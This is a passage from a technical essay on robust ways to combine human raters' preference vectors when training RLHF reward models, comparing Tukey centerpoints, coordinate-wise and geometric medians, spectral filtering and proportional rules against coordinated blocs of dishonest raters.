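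The example looks less reassuring for rankings. The vector (0.5, 0.5) points in the same direction as (10, 10), so the aggregate ranks every pair of answers the way the bloc does, with margins one twentieth as large. Before the attack, the whole triangle is tied for greatest depth, and a developer who took its centre of gravity would get (0, 0), which scores all answers equally. A single attacker is enough to move this result to (0.5, 0.5), which is further than the same attacker moves the average.

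This happens because the honest groups cancel out exactly, so the smallest push decides the direction of both the average and the centerpoint. Real raters are unlikely to be balanced so precisely. The bloc's ranking also has some honest support here, since on any pair where the bloc has a preference, at least one of the groups at (1, 0) and (0, 1) shares it. But the example shows that the centerpoint can stay inside the honest hull and still produce the ranking the bloc wanted.

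The choice among centerpoints matters too. With 45 attackers, (0.5, 0.5) is still the deepest location, with 60 of the 135 raters on its thinnest side, while locations further along the segment have only 45. A developer who always takes a Tukey median would get (0.5, 0.5) with up to 59 attackers. This extra tolerance depends on how the honest raters are arranged, and the simplex argument shows that it can't be guaranteed in general.

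### The same problem in networks of machines

The honest-hull guarantee comes from work in distributed computing on resilient vector consensus, the problem of getting machines to agree on a vector when some of them are faulty or hostile. Each machine starts with its own vector, and the honest ones must settle on a common vector inside the hull of their starting points. A hostile machine may send any values, including different ones to different neighbours.

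Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example of why the hull matters. Three honest machines hold the probability lists (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth machine is faulty. If they settle each number separately, they may agree on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the honest range, but the list adds up to 1/2, so it isn't a set of probabilities. Any point in the honest hull adds up to 1. More generally, the hull preserves every linear constraint that all the honest vectors satisfy.

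Vaidya and Garg prove that agreement with f faulty machines requires both n ≥ (d+1)f + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 1. The first condition is the same as f < n/(d+1), and its proof is the simplex argument above. The second is needed because the machines must agree by exchanging messages, without a central coordinator. A developer who holds all the raters' vectors in one place needs only the first. To show that the two conditions are sufficient, they have the machines pick a point that lies in the hull of every group of n − f vectors. At least one of those groups is entirely honest, so the point lies in the hull of honest vectors. The proof from Helly's theorem used nearly the same intersection of hulls to produce the centerpoint.

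In *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint*, Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) call a location safe if it is certain to lie in the interior of the honest hull whichever machines are hostile. They show that, at the limit, the safe locations are exactly the interior centerpoints. They also simulated 100 honest robots trying to meet at one place in a square that also held 20 hostile robots. The honest robots met whether the hostile ones stood still, moved back and forth, or headed for the corners. Every honest robot had few enough hostile neighbours for the theorem to apply, so the simulation illustrates the guarantee but does not test what happens beyond it.

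In *Interplay Between Resilience and Accuracy in Resilient Vector Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks*, Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) point out that beyond the limit, a centerpoint can be arbitrarily far from the honest hull. They suggest splitting the vector into shorter pieces to tolerate more hostile machines, at some loss of accuracy. Suppose two of seven machines are hostile and each vector has three numbers. Guaranteeing a result in the honest hull would take nine machines, but seven are enough to handle the first two numbers as a pair and the third on its own. The pair then stays in the hull of the honest pairs and the third number stays within the honest range, but the combined result may fall outside the honest hull. For raters, this would mean choosing which features to treat together and giving up the guarantee on answers that differ in features from more than one piece.

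*Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (Huang, Liu and Shi, 2026) avoids the limit by using more information. Each machine tracks how far its neighbours' reports have been from the median over time and ignores those that are persistently far off. The method assumes that most of each honest machine's neighbours are honest and that the honest machines form a connected network. Neither condition becomes stricter as the dimension grows. The method aims for agreement among honest machines but does not require the agreed value to lie in the honest hull. It probably transfers badly to raters. Honest machines move towards one another as they exchange messages, so a machine that stays far away is suspicious. Honest raters with unusual values have no reason to move, so a reputation system would end up excluding them.

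*Dynamic Diameter in High-Dimensions against Adaptive Adversary and Beyond* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) uses a centerpoint as a reference point for data that changes over time. The adversary can see the algorithm's random choices and delete data, so it could delete any data point chosen as the reference. A centerpoint stays in the convex hull of the remaining points until the adversary has deleted at least n/(d+1) of the original n points. This is the honest-hull guarantee with deleted points in place of dishonest raters.

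### The argument from voting theory

Voting theory gives another reason to want a deep location, besides resistance to attack. In spatial models of voting, each voter has an ideal point in a space of policies and prefers policies closer to it. When the space has more than one dimension, usually no policy beats every other by majority. The minimax rule chooses the policy whose worst result against any rival is least bad, and Nehring and Puppe note that this policy is the Tukey median.

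Suppose a rival policy is a small step from policy x in some direction. The rival wins the voters whose ideal points lie beyond the midpoint of the step. As the step shrinks, these become all the voters strictly on the far side of a cut through x. So the largest vote any rival can get against x is one minus the depth of x, and the deepest policy keeps this vote smallest. If x is a centerpoint, no rival can win more than d/(d+1) of the vote, which is two thirds in the plane.

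This argument assumes that voters care about ordinary distance, which depends on the units of each dimension. Nehring and Puppe assume less. Their planner knows each voter's favourite point and that satisfaction falls off quadratically around it, but not how each voter trades one dimension against another. To compare two options, the planner works out the fewest votes each could expect under any belief about those trade-offs that the evidence allows. An option wins if it does at least as well as every other in these comparisons.

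With no further assumption, if two voters share a favourite and all the others have different ones, the shared favourite wins, even if it is far from everyone else. This is because the planner can be sure of two votes for it and of at most one for any other option. Two colluding raters could then beat a thousand honest ones by submitting the same vector. Nehring and Puppe add the assumption that a voter's favourite point reveals nothing about their trade-offs. They prove that winners then always exist and are always Tukey medians, with a further condition that selects among them when there are ties.

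The added assumption may suit raters. Suppose a rater's dissatisfaction with a reward function is the average squared difference between its rewards and their own over a common set of answers. Then dissatisfaction is quadratic, and the trade-offs are the same for everyone because they depend only on the answers. But a developer could calculate those trade-offs from the answers. Nehring and Puppe argue that once the trade-offs are known, the Tukey median is no longer the best choice for welfare, although it remains the minimax choice. So their theorem supports the centerpoint most strongly when the developer knows little about what raters want beyond their vectors.

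A less conditional advantage is that stretching, rotating or mixing the features leaves every location's depth unchanged, as long as the vectors change to match. This matters for features taken from inside a language model, which have no natural units or axes. Merely redescribing the features can change the preferences given by either the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, which is the location with the smallest total distance to all points.

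Raters can still gain by misreporting. Nehring and Puppe described the Tukey median as "frequently manipulable" in a 2023 version of their paper, and known impossibility theorems rule out full strategyproofness for preferences this varied. Strategyproof methods may also perform poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof RLHF method must, in the worst case, fall short of the best policy by at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of raters. The proof turns such a method into a voting rule and uses a classic result that only a dictatorship is strategyproof when there are three or more possible winners.

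The Tukey median limits the effect of misreporting. If k raters misreport together, the depth of the outcome, measured against everyone's true favourites, falls by at most 2k raters. With 1,000 raters and nine features, the outcome has at least 100 raters on every side when everyone reports truthfully. A coalition of 20 could reduce this to 60 at most. This limit on the loss grows in proportion to the size of the coalition, whereas under the arithmetic mean a single rater can obtain any outcome. Nehring and Puppe call the bound rough, and how far the outcome moves depends on how densely the raters cluster around the middle.

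### A proposal without a trial

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on a centerpoint of human raters. In the closest work, Kleine Buening and colleagues aggregate human raters' vectors with a simpler median. *RoPoLL* uses robust aggregation on score vectors from LLM judges, which fail in ways human raters don't, such as returning all zeros when software can't read their output. Liu and colleagues' statistical review of RLHF leaves open whether the target should be an average, something personalised or "a robust aggregate".

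The case for centerpoints therefore comes from geometry, distributed computing and voting theory. In those fields the points are usually given, since a robot's position is known and a voter can name a favourite budget. A rater's vector, however, has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy labels. No experiment has yet measured how well a language model trained on a centerpoint of such vectors would answer, whether or not some of the raters coordinate to mislabel.

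## The case for cheaper medians

Estimators that don't rely on Tukey depth can also stop a minority of false raters from moving the result arbitrarily far. A computer can find them quickly even with thousands of features, when an exact Tukey median is impractical to compute. With d features, a centerpoint's worst-case guarantee ends at 1/(d+1) of the raters, or 10% with nine features, while the two best-known alternatives stay within a bounded distance of the honest raters against any bloc smaller than half.

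### Two medians that are easy to compute

The coordinate-wise median needs only sorting, since it takes the middle weight on each feature.

The geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a balance of forces. Each rater pulls the location towards their own vector with the same strength, however far away that vector is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel. With the arithmetic mean, the pull grows with distance.

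The geometric median has no formula when there are two or more features, but the Weiszfeld iteration, published in 1937, finds it by repeated averaging. The version in *RoPoLL* has four steps.

1. Start at the arithmetic mean.
2. Give each rater an influence of one divided by their distance from the current location, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Move to the average of the vectors, weighted by influence.
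4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the location barely moves.

The earlier example has 30 honest raters at each of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If nine fake accounts are added at (10, 10), the iteration starts at the new mean, (0.91, 0.91). A fake account is about 14 times as far from there as the two nearest honest groups, so it gets about a fourteenth of the influence of a rater in those groups. The estimate moves to (0.37, 0.37), then (0.33, 0.33), and settles at (0.31, 0.31). Each pass reads every weight once, about four million numbers for 1,000 raters and 4,096 features.

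The table shows what happens as the bloc grows.

| Raters in the bloc | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Centerpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.21, 0.21) | the whole triangle |
| 9 | (0, 0) | (0.31, 0.31) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 29 | (0, 0) | (0.49, 0.49) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 44 | (1, 1) | (0.62, 0.62) | only (0.5, 0.5) |
| 89 | (1, 1) | (3.20, 3.20) | the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (10, 10) |

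The coordinate-wise median does best against a small bloc, which doesn't move it at all. Both cheaper medians leave the triangle formed by the honest raters' vectors once the bloc has more than 30 members, while the centerpoint stays inside until the bloc has 45. But when the bloc has 61 or more members, the Tukey median is the bloc's own vector, so the bloc can put it anywhere. The cheaper medians stay bounded until the bloc has 90 members, the same as the number of honest raters.

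Exaggeration doesn't help the bloc against the geometric median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out that moving a vector directly away from the geometric median leaves the median where it was. The bloc would get the same result by reporting (1,000, 1,000).

*RoPoLL* also uses a general guarantee of this kind. If at least a share 1 − α of the raters lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of that point, wherever the other raters are. This distance is 1.11r when 30% of raters are false and 1.74r when 45% are. The formula doesn't include the number of features, but r usually grows with it because differences on many features add up.

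### Raters who want a better outcome for themselves

Another reason to use a median is that it can leave self-interested raters with nothing to gain by lying, although saboteurs will lie anyway.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single self-interested rater can ruin a method that maximises the raters' average reward. In a version of their example with round numbers, ten raters have the weights (1, 0, 0) and an eleventh has (0, 1, 0). Answer A has features (0.98, 0, 0) and answer B has (0, 0.1, 0.99). The group's total reward is 9.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The eleventh rater then labels as if their weights were (0, 0, 10), putting all the weight on a feature nobody cares about. B's total now appears to be 9.9, so B wins. The eleventh rater gains 0.1, and the group loses 9.7. The coordinate-wise median of the reported vectors is still (1, 0, 0), so A would win under the median.

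The impossibility result described earlier means that a fully strategyproof method with n raters can deliver only 1/n of the total reward of the best policy. For example, if a single rater decides, they may choose an answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else over an answer worth almost 1 to each of the n raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by restricting the problem. Each policy, meaning a way of answering prompts, produces answers with some average amount of every feature. They assume that the achievable averages fill a hyperrectangle (a box in d dimensions), so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever the others are. The best policy for a given vector then pushes each feature to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. Only the signs matter, so the coordinate-wise median amounts to a separate majority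 vote on each feature. A rater who wants more detail can't gain by lying about it, because they already have what they want if the median weight on detail is positive, and reporting a larger positive weight won't change the median's sign if it is negative.

The box assumption seems too strong for language models. Detailed answers are usually longer, so a developer can't maximize detail and minimize length at once. When features constrain each other, the sizes of the weights matter again and raters have a reason to exaggerate.

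The method, called the pessimistic median of MLEs, still has to estimate the vectors from labels, even with the box. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the vector that makes a rater's labels most probable.

1. Fit a preference vector to each rater's labels.
2. Around each fitted vector, mark out a region that very probably contains the rater's true vector. The region is wide in directions that the rater's comparisons hardly tested.
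3. Pick one vector from each region, in every possible way, and collect the coordinate-wise medians that result.
4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any of those medians, and return the policy with the highest score.

Estimation error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. If each rater gives m labels, the most a rater can gain by lying is of order κ√(d/m), where κ is larger when that rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. With honest raters, the loss in average reward compared with the best policy is at most of order

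√(d/n) + c·n·√(d/m)

where c measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms. The same bound on the loss holds if raters follow any strategy that is never worse for them than the alternatives. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and exaggerating in the true direction only makes the sign harder to misread.

The second term of the bound is very large in practice. With 1,000 raters, nine features and c equal to 1, reducing it to 1 would take nine million labels per rater. The bound is probably loose, because the proof sums every rater's estimation error, but the median on any feature can't move by more than the largest single error.

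The first term has a more serious problem. It relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which is guaranteed when opinions are symmetric around the average but not in general. If 60% of raters give a feature the weight 1 and 40% give it −4, the average is −1 and the median is 1, however many raters there are. A developer who used the median to maximise average reward would then push this feature the wrong way. The preprint reports no experiments to show how much either problem matters.

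There is also some evidence that ordinary RLHF is less open to strategic lying than these results suggest. *Algorithmic Impact* finds that if raters always pick the answer they prefer, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule, which is again a vote on each issue.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a limiting case in which raters can change which answer they pick but not how consistently they pick it, though real labels are noisier than that.

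Strategyproofness means that no rater can gain by lying alone, but raters who coordinate can still gain by trading votes. Suppose five raters each want the result as close as possible to their own vector. Carla is at (10, −1), Deniz is at (−1, 10), and the others are at (−2, 3), (0, 0) and (3, −2). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). If Carla falsely reports 10 on the second feature and Deniz falsely reports 10 on the first, the median moves to (3, 3). Their distance from the result falls from 10.0 to 8.1, while the other three raters end up further from it. Neither would lie alone, because each lie helps only the other person. The new median also lies outside the hull of the three honest raters. A centerpoint would not be guaranteed to stay inside that hull either, because two raters in five are more than a third.

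The geometric median isn't strategyproof, even against a single rater. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how many times closer a rater can bring the result to their true opinion by lying. With many raters whose vectors follow a smooth distribution, the gain is small if opinions vary about equally in all directions. It can be larger if raters are polarised on some features, because a rater then does best by reporting a vector closer to the polarised directions. If everyone does this, the reported opinions become more polarised than the real ones. The researchers suggest weakening each rater's pull along polarised features, but leave open how to compute the right adjustment.

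### An experiment with LLM judges

The main experimental evidence for the geometric median comes from *RoPoLL*, whose raters are LLMs, not people. Thirteen models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, scored answers from three benmarks: 1,000 samples from HelpSteer 2 with five scores per answer, 1,000 from UltraFeedback with four, and 100 from HelpSteer 3 with one. The researchers formed juries of three LLM judges and replaced some of the judges' scores with false ones, at rates from 0% to 50%. They then measured the root-mean-square error between the jury's combined scores and the benchmark's reference scores.

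| False scores | Error of the geometric median against the mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros | within about 0.3 points of each other |
| Reference scores turned upside down | within about 0.3 points of each other |
| Each score set at random to the minimum or maximum | 1.18 against 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, one jury, 30% false) |
| Scores far outside the scale | 9.2 against 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, another jury, 40% false) |

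HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so a simple check that rejected impossible scores would have protected the mean in the last row. The geometric median's error in that row is far lower than the mean's, but at 9.2 it is still useless on that scale. If each score is false with a probability of 40%, at least two of the three LLM judges are wrong 35% of the time, and no median is reliable when most of the scores are false.

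In the more informative third row, each false score is possible on its own, but the combination is odd, such as the maximum for two qualities and zero for the rest. The geometric median reduced the error by about 19%. The coordinate-wise median matched it on the other three kinds of corruption but not on this one, because it is computed separately for each score.

This protection added little error on clean data, where the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when unbiased noise around the reference replaced scores. The mean is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects only honest mistakes.

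The experiment is weaker evidence about coordinated human raters. It corrupted scores at random, whereas a bloc keeps the same members and chooses its labels to serve a purpose. It also used at most five scores per answer, and the weaknesses of both medians grow with the number of features.

### How the error grows with the number of features

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, compare the Tukey median with the coordinate-wise median. They assume that honest vectors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that a share ε of the data comes from anywhere an adversary likes. The task is to find the center of the honest distribution. Ignoring constants, the worst-case squared error is

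- max(d/n, ε²) for the Tukey median, when ε is below about a fifth
- d × max(1/n, ε²) for the coordinate-wise median

The d/n term is ordinary sampling error, which remains even if every rater is honest. The ε² term is the error from false raters, and the coordinate-wise median multiplies it by d. If a tenth of the raters are false and the total number is unlimited, the Tukey median's error, as a distance, is of order 0.1 for any number of features. The coordinate-wise median's error is of order 0.2 with five features, 1 with 100 and 6.4 with 4,096. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on the Tukey median's rate.

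The geometric median has the same weakness. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, its error can be of order ε√d even with unlimited data. *RoPoLL* accepts this because √d is at most about 2.2 with five scores. However, √d is 64 for LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features.

An attack on 100 features shows where the factor comes from. Honest weights on each feature have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of the raters are false, and they all report a weight of 1 on every feature, which is unremarkable on any single feature. The median on each feature moves by 0.14, which over 100 features adds up to a distance of 0.14 × √100 = 1.4. The geometric median moves by about 1.1 and the arithmetic mean by 1.0, so both medians do slightly worse than the mean. They would do better than the mean if the false raters reported more extreme weights, because only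 the mean would keep moving.

A shift of 1.4 has a large effect when two answers differ in the direction of the shift, even though a typical honest rater is 10 away from the center. If answer A has slightly more of every feature than answer B, only about 8% of honest raters would prefer A by as large a margin as the coordinate-wise median gives it.

### Filtering out the raters who inflate the variance

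Spectral filtering can catch this attack because false raters can move the average far only by being far from the center in a shared direction, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the direction in which all weights rise together is 9.9 instead of 1. If the false raters were only 1 away from the center, the variance would be 0.99 and the filter would not detect them, but they would shift the average by only 0.1.

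The algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute the average vector and find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest raters would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each rater lies from the average along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more raters than an honest population would have.
4. Remove the raters beyond that distance and start again.

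According to *The Broader Landscape*, every method known before 2016 either took exponentially longer as features were added or had an error that grew with the number of features. Two papers that year gave the first efficient algorithms that avoid both problems, one of them with an error of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε). The second term doesn't depend on the number of features, d, and is about 0.15 when a tenth of the raters are false (ε = 0.1), close to the Tukey median's 0.1. The method also works under replacement corruption, even if the adversary sees the honest data first.

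This result assumes that honest vectors follow a normal distribution and that the developer knows how much they vary in each direction. If the developer doesn't know the variances, a version of the method still works, but the number of raters needed grows with d² instead of d. If the developer knows only an upper limit on the variance, the second term rises to √ε, or about 0.32 when a tenth of the raters are false. No method can do better under that weaker assumption, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension*. Their version of the Tukey median first averages the data in random groups to cope with honest vectors that are sometimes extreme.

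These assumptions are harder to defend for human raters than for measurement errors. Honest raters may form separate groups rather than a single bell-shaped distribution, and nobody knows in advance how much they should disagree. The filter would also remove the ratings of an honest minority who shared the bloc's views, whereas a centerpoint calculation would still include them.

### Preferences that all honest raters share

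The best argument for a centerpoint over these alternatives is that it stays in the honest hull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which the coordinate-wise median doesn't, even without false raters. With honest raters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median weight on every feature is 0, so the aggregate is (0, 0, 0). But the weights of every point in the honest hull add up to 1. If answer A has one more unit of each feature than answer B, all three raters prefer A, but the median scores them equally.

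A small change makes the result worse. Suppose the raters are at (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1). Each of them prefers A by 0.8. The coordinate-wise median is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which puts B ahead by 0.3, reversing a unanimous preference even though nobody lied. Every centerpoint of these raters puts A ahead by 0.8.

In the original example, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is in the hull. It takes less computation than a centerpoint and can protect the shared preference against a larger bloc. Suppose there are 30 honest raters at each of the three points, and a bloc reports hugely negative weights on all three features. The geometric median leaves the honest hull as soon as the bloc has one member, but it still favours A until the bloc has 52. A centerpoint is safe only against a bloc of fewer than 30, because at 30 the bloc's own vector becomes a centerpoint.

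The comparison comes out differently when honest raters share a slight preference on one feature but disagree widely on others. Suppose all 90 honest raters give accuracy a weight of 0.1. On two other features they form three equal groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 10 away from the middle. One false rater who reports a hugely negative weight on accuracy and the middle value on the other two features lowers the geometric median's weight on accuracy by 0.11. This makes the weight negative, reversing a preference that all 90 honest raters share. Any centerpoint keeps the weight at exactly 0.1 against up to 29 such false raters. The coordinate-wise median keeps it there against up to 89, but only because the shared preference concerns a single feature.

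## The case against reducing raters to one point

Centerpoints and the medians that are faster to compute estimate the middle of the honest raters. When raters want different things, that middle may match nobody's preferences. In the earlier example with three equal groups, the average gives every answer the same score, although every rater has firm preferences. Critics of reducing raters to one point argue that a developer should keep the disagreement and then decide how a model should act on it.

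### Disagreement as information

The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently. Repeated judgments can then show whether a disagreement comes from an ambiguous item, a rater's stable tendencies, a difference between groups or a change of context. This record is of little use if training discards it. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even a diverse set of ratings can produce a narrow model if training reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

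*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority vote, 0.146 with a randomly chosen rating, and only 0.039 with full consensus. This is good evidence against discarding minority ratings, but much weaker evidence against using a single aggregate, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating.

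Some disagreement isn't worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express real preferences before asking how to combine them. Removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings in their data by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and a method that preserved all the disagreement would have preserved this error too.

### Several reward models instead of one

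The most direct alternative is to sort raters into clusters and fit a reward model to each. A developer can also give every rater a personal reward model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses both. Its personal models share one set of features, learned from everybody's labels, and differ only in a short list of weights. Smaller clusters fit their members' values better but leave less data for each model, so the estimates are noisier.

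Halpern, Micha and colleagues object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that clustering raters assumes stable, coherent groups. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and the same person's preferences change with context. Halpern and colleagues instead learn a small set of weighted reward functions. For each pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that prefer one answer should match the share of raters who prefer it. The number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the two shares.

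This method doesn't need rater identifiers, but the functions it finds may not correspond to any real group, because many populations would produce the same pooled shares. A developer then trains one language model for each function. The system can show users several answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

A developer who wants a single model can instead maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Park and colleagues connect this approach to the egalitarian principle in social choice theory. The approach stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but the developer has to know who belongs to which group.

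### Agreement in proportion to numbers

Proportional rules aim for something between majority rule and equal treatment of groups. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show how far the arithmetic mean is from being proportional. They consider a majority and a minority, each with a single preference vector of length 1, and assume that the feature differences between answers are equally likely to point in any direction. Two vectors separated by an angle φ then rank a random pair of answers differently with probability φ/180°.

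Suppose the minority has 30% of the raters and its vector is 120° from the majority's. The average points 25° away from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 25/120, or 21%, of the disputed pairs. If the vectors are 170° apart, its share falls to 4%. If they are exactly opposite, the average points in the majority's direction and the minority loses every disputed pair.

Strategic reporting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that brings the average exactly to its own true preference. Feffer and colleagues prove that if neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

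Baharav and colleagues ask whether any fixed vector can do better. They call a rule individually proportional if every group of raters who share a vector, and make up a share α of the population, agrees with the aggregate on at least a share α of all pairs in the long run. A rule's proportionality level is the lowest ratio of agreement to α across these groups, so an individually proportional rule has a level of at least 1. The arithmetic mean can have a level of 0, as the example with opposite vectors shows.

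The angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the raters' vectors, always passes if feature differences are equally common in all directions. In the example, it lies 0.3 × 120° = 36° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 36/120, or 30%, of the disputed pairs. The minority would also win 30% if the two groups' vectors were 170° apart.

The general proof shows that the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180° from the vector of a group with share α. For a group with 20% of the raters, this limit is 144°. Suppose the limit failed, and the group's vector was 150° from the angular mean.

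1. Treat directions as points on a sphere. Each rater pulls the aggregate towards their own vector, with a strength proportional to the angle. At the angular mean these pulls cancel, so the other raters together pull away from the group as hard as the group pulls towards itself.
2. Move the aggregate 72° further away from the group, along the great circle through both points. It passes the point opposite the group and ends up 138° from the group on the other side.
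3. The group's part of the weighted sum falls by 0.2 × (150² − 138²) = 691. The other raters' part falls by at least 173, because the move starts in the direction they were pulling.
4. The total is now smaller, so the starting point was not the angular mean after all.

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three datasets: the choices of 137 countries in self-driving-car dilemmas (the Moral Machine), of 404 people allocating kidneys, and of 19 people allocating donated food. Three of the rules produce a fixed vector. The other two, the Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda, rank each batch of items separately. Proportional Sequential Borda fills the ranking one place at a time and reduces the weight of voters who favoured the item just placed.

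On the original data, all five rules performed almost identically. The angle between two voters' vectors averaged only 21° for the Moral Machine, 57° for kidneys and 62° for food, and the three fixed vectors were within 6° of each other on every dataset. The researchers then increased disagreement by keeping only two features, chosen to spread the voters out. For kidneys, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The table gives the resulting proportionality levels.

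| Two-feature data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean was the only fixed vector to pass on all three. In smaller samples of especially divided voters, the arithmetic mean, the geometric median and the Borda count were around 1 or lower, while the other two rules did much better.

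The test is easy to pass here, though. Each voter counted as a separate group, so a kidney voter was entitled to agreement on only one pair in 404. At the angular mean's level of 3.3, the worst-off voter agreed with it on about 0.8% of pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda raised this to 19%, but it isn't a fixed reward function. The theorem protects people meaningfully only when many of them share nearly the same vector.

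The comparison didn't include a centerpoint or any dishonest voters. The rules differed only after the researchers had altered the data, so the comparison also gives little reason to think proportionality would change the outcome for a typical group of raters.

### A bloc and a minority with the same labels

A rule that sees only labels must treat a coordinated bloc and a sincere minority alike, and no choice of formula can remove this difficulty for proportional rules. Suppose 80% of raters share one vector and 20% share another. If the 20% are sincere, a proportional rule should give them a fifth of the disputed pairs, but if they are a coordinated bloc, they should get none. A rule that gives them 5% gives a sincere minority 15 percentage points too few or a bloc 5 points too many. For any share up to 20%, the two possible errors add up to 20 points, so a rule can reduce one only by increasing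 the other.

The next table compares several rules, again assuming that vectors have length 1 and that feature differences point in all directions equally often. The worst-off rule here picks the vector that maximises agreement with whichever group agrees with it less.

| Rule | Disputed pairs won by the 20%, vectors 120° apart | Vectors 170° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise, geometric or Tukey median | 0% | 0% |
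| Arithmetic mean | 12% | 2% |
| Angular mean | 20% | 20% |
| Worst-off rule | 50% | 50% |

All three medians return the majority's vector, so the minority has no influence, whether it is a coordinated bloc or sincere. A centerpoint that isn't a Tukey median is less predictable. With three features or fewer, a centerpoint must have more than 20% of raters on every side, so the majority's vector is the only centerpoint. With nine features, the requirement falls to 10%, and every point on the segment between the two groups' vectors is a centerpoint, including the 20% group's own vector. A developer who accepts any centerpoint could therefore get exactly the vector a bloc wanted.

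The worst-off rule is the most vulnerable to coordinated mislabelling. The group would still win half the disputed pairs with 1% of the raters instead of 20%, so a few fake accounts could have a great deal of influence if the developer treated them as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such rules are also not strategyproof.

The angular mean limits a bloc's influence more tightly, but a bloc can exceed its proportional share by exaggerating. If the 20% at 120° report a vector almost opposite to the majority's, the angular mean moves from 24° to nearly 36° from the majority's vector, and the bloc wins 30% of the disputed pairs. The arithmetic mean of unit vectors would be at most 14° from the majority's vector, according to a bound that Feffer and colleagues prove. Using the angular mean to protect minorities therefore lets a bloc of this size pull the result about two and a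 half times as far from the majority's vector.

Researchers have met the same conflict in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. *FedPCA* (2025) found that a method designed for fairness gave extra weight to devices with rare data, but also to devices with wrong labels. Adding a robust method reduced the weight of both. This happens because the shared model predicts both kinds of data badly, so a high error doesn't show which kind a device has. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that attackers become harder to identify as honest devices differ more from one another.

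Filters for careless human raters have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several filters and found that some were much more likely than others to remove sincere people who disagreed. Most spammers answered in patterns like those of good raters, and the easily detected ones tended to give the same answer every time. With most filters, removing more people reduced the variety of opinion without making the filter more accurate.

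Halpern and colleagues propose removing reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. This filter also can't distinguish insincerity from an unpopular opinion. If the 20% oppose the majority on every pair, their reward function disagrees with 80% of labels, while the majority's disagrees with 20%. A cut-off at three times the lowest possible disagreement, here 60%, would remove the minority's function whether or not the minority was honest.

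*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) studies datasets in which the genuine part may be a minority. Its algorithms return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and a small amount of trusted data can then identify the right one. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) notes that roughly log(1/α) trusted points are enough to do this if a share α of the data is genuine.

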